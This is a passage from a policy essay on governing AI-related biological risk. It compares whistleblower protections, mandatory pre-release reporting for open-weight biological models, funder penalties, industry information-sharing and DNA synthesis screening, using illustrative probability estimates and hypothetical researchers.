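Twenty specialists at $300,000 a year each would cost $6 million a year. The British government gave its AI Security Institute an extra £120 million in October 2026, according to Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, so money needn't be the obstacle for a national government. Trust is a harder problem, because companies show CAISI their unreleased models voluntarily and might show it less if it also investigated complaints from their staff. A separate office could handle the complaints and borrow CAISI's scientists when needed.

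Some evidence suggests that confidential expert review is practical. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February Risk Report and calls this the first external review of its kind (listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*). But Anthropic chose to share the report, so the review doesn't show what would happen to a finding that a company wanted to hide. The closest precedent for a recipient with the power to act on a disclosure is the CDC, which suspended Texas A&M's research within months of learning about the unreported infection.

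Mandatory reporting before an open-weight release ranks a close second, and may rank first for open models. In comments to NIST, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), who worked with SecureBio, proposed testing a model before release both with its safeguards and after further training had removed them. If only the second version exceeded a danger threshold, a standard could forbid open release. They proposed this even though the models of early 2024 didn't seem to them to increase biological risk much.

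The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) covers biological models in more detail. It proposes extra scrutiny for models whose developers claim worrying abilities, models trained on highly sensitive biological data, and models trained with more than 10^23 operations. Most of the models in Epoch AI's database would probably meet none of these criteria, which would limit the burden. The Center also wants the government or an outside body to supply standard tests so that small laboratories don't have to invent their own.

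Developers could start with tests they already use. The Center describes how ESM3's developers used an ordinary performance measure to compare two versions of the model, one of them trained without potentially worrying viral sequences. That version did worse on viral proteins without losing much elsewhere. A developer could run a similar comparison before release and send the scores to a regulator, since they reveal much less than a dangerous design would.

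A duty to send the results to the government some weeks before publishing the weights would fix the timing problem, but neither set of comments asks for exactly that. It would also strengthen reporting, because it would apply to Owen's laboratory whether or not Owen dared to complain. No country seems to have tried such a rule on biological models, so there is no record of how many dangers it would catch. Dishonest developers could still run weak tests or publish the weights before sending the results, and foreign developers could ignore the rule.

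Protecting contractors and academics, whom SB 53 leaves out, would cost governments little and could begin with a short amendment to existing law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also supported safe harbours for outside evaluators who test in good faith. Ganz and Koch propose protecting testing organisations as well as the people who work for them, and letting foreign workers stay in the country temporarily while they pursue a claim.

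Suppose half the people who see a danger are employees, who report it 40% of the time, and half are contractors or academics, who report it 20% of the time. The average is 30%, as in the original example. If protection raised the second group's rate to 40%, the average would be 40%, and reports would stop eight dangerous models in 100 instead of six.

The evidence on the size of this effect is poor. Ganz and Koch say that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, more than twice the share that Dyck and his colleagues credited to employees. Both figures cover only detected frauds, so neither measures how many more people report when the law protects them. Protection is still worth having, because Ines currently risks her livelihood to do what the public would want.

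Funders have more influence over Owen's supervisor than any whistleblower law does. In July 2026 the White House published its long-delayed replacement for the 2024 policy on high-risk biological research. It prohibits federal funding for some studies and expands independent review, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Its only AI measure is a planned group of officials to monitor developments, including research done entirely on computers. Owen's protein model would interest this group, but the policy doesn't require his laboratory to report before it publishes.

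The government's November 2026 policy on synthetic DNA is an example of a stronger condition. Scientists who break its rules can lose their federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and one scientist's violation can count against the whole university. A funder could impose the same penalties for releasing dangerous weights without reporting it. Universities would then want to check models before release, which would strengthen the first link where it is weakest. Journals could require a similar check, though they have less influence over a laboratory than its funder does.

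A shared channel would help most when several developers have the same flaw, as in Ines's test of three filters. The Johns Hopkins Center proposed a forum for government, industry and biosecurity experts. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses, but university laboratories don't belong to the group. Anthropic's warning to other companies about the covert service for life scientists shows why sharing is useful, although the service kept running.

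A channel becomes more likely to leak as it gains members. If each member has an independent 1% chance of leaking a finding, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 10% with 10 members and 33% with 40. Each finding should therefore go only to the members that can fix the problem. A channel among competitors also can't replace a government recipient, because members that all want to release their own models have little reason to challenge one another's releases.

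Rewards come last for biology, though they work reasonably well elsewhere. Beri and Baker note that the SEC's programme brought in more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. But these rewards depend on a fine, which a legal release wouldn't bring, and they can also overload the recipient with weak tips. If rewards raised reporting from 0.3 to 0.45 but the extra tips lowered the third link from 0.5 to 0.33, the two changes would roughly cancel out.

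### Would controls on DNA do more?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think legislators should focus on screening DNA and RNA orders instead. A design for a dangerous virus can't infect anyone until somebody makes the virus. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes companies that make DNA and RNA as one of the few chokepoints between biological knowledge and the ability to use it. Screening works even if nobody noticed that a model was dangerous, and it keeps working after the model is openly released. It can also stop somebody who has never used AI.

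An open letter in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) asked for screening and recordkeeping to be required by law. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, and the letter called screening one of the most effective and least restrictive measures available. The AI companies also had a self-interested reason to support it, since ChinaTalk notes that most of the burden would fall on DNA suppliers. Supporters of screening don't generally oppose disclosure, but their argument implies that disclosure matters less than screening.

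Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, an order sent to a random supplier would have about a 72% chance of being screened effectively. This isn't directly comparable with the 6% in the disclosure example, because one figure is for orders and the other is for models, and an attacker wouldn't choose a supplier at random. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that a legislature with time for only one law should choose screening.

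NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a US government policy of 5 November 2026 that will require scientists with federal life-science funding to buy DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. NIST will verify the screening software, which will send flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover private buyers, and a later administration could change it.

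Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, supports a law for the whole industry in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He complains that suppliers who skip biosecurity checks can win orders away from competitors who pay for them. A national law would not cover suppliers abroad, and about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful because foreign companies that want American customers may adopt American rules. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulators.

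Even complete screening coverage would leave gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins calls screening necessary but only one tool among many, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news story based on reporting by *Science*. She notes that the new policy applies only to new DNA-making machines, while many older ones are already in laboratories. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks too. RAND (2026) likewise found that no single safeguard is enough and recommends nine that work together, including better screening, managed access to sensitive AI systems, and sharing warning signs between companies and governments.

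Screening depends on people reporting its failures, so disclosure adds more to it than it would if the two worked separately. Suppliers believed that their checks worked, and they could fix the software flaw that the Paraphrase Project found only because two scientists told them about it. If the two did work separately, disclosure would add little. For example, if screening stopped 72% of attempts and disclosure independently prevented 6% of the rest, together they would stop about 74%.

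A supplier's own staff may be the only people who know that it has been skipping its checks to save money. Unlike Ruth, someone who exposed this could point to a broken rule and an agency that could remove the supplier from the approved list. If a university had knowingly spent federal grants on uncertified DNA, a laboratory technician who reported it might even qualify for a reward under the False Claims Act.
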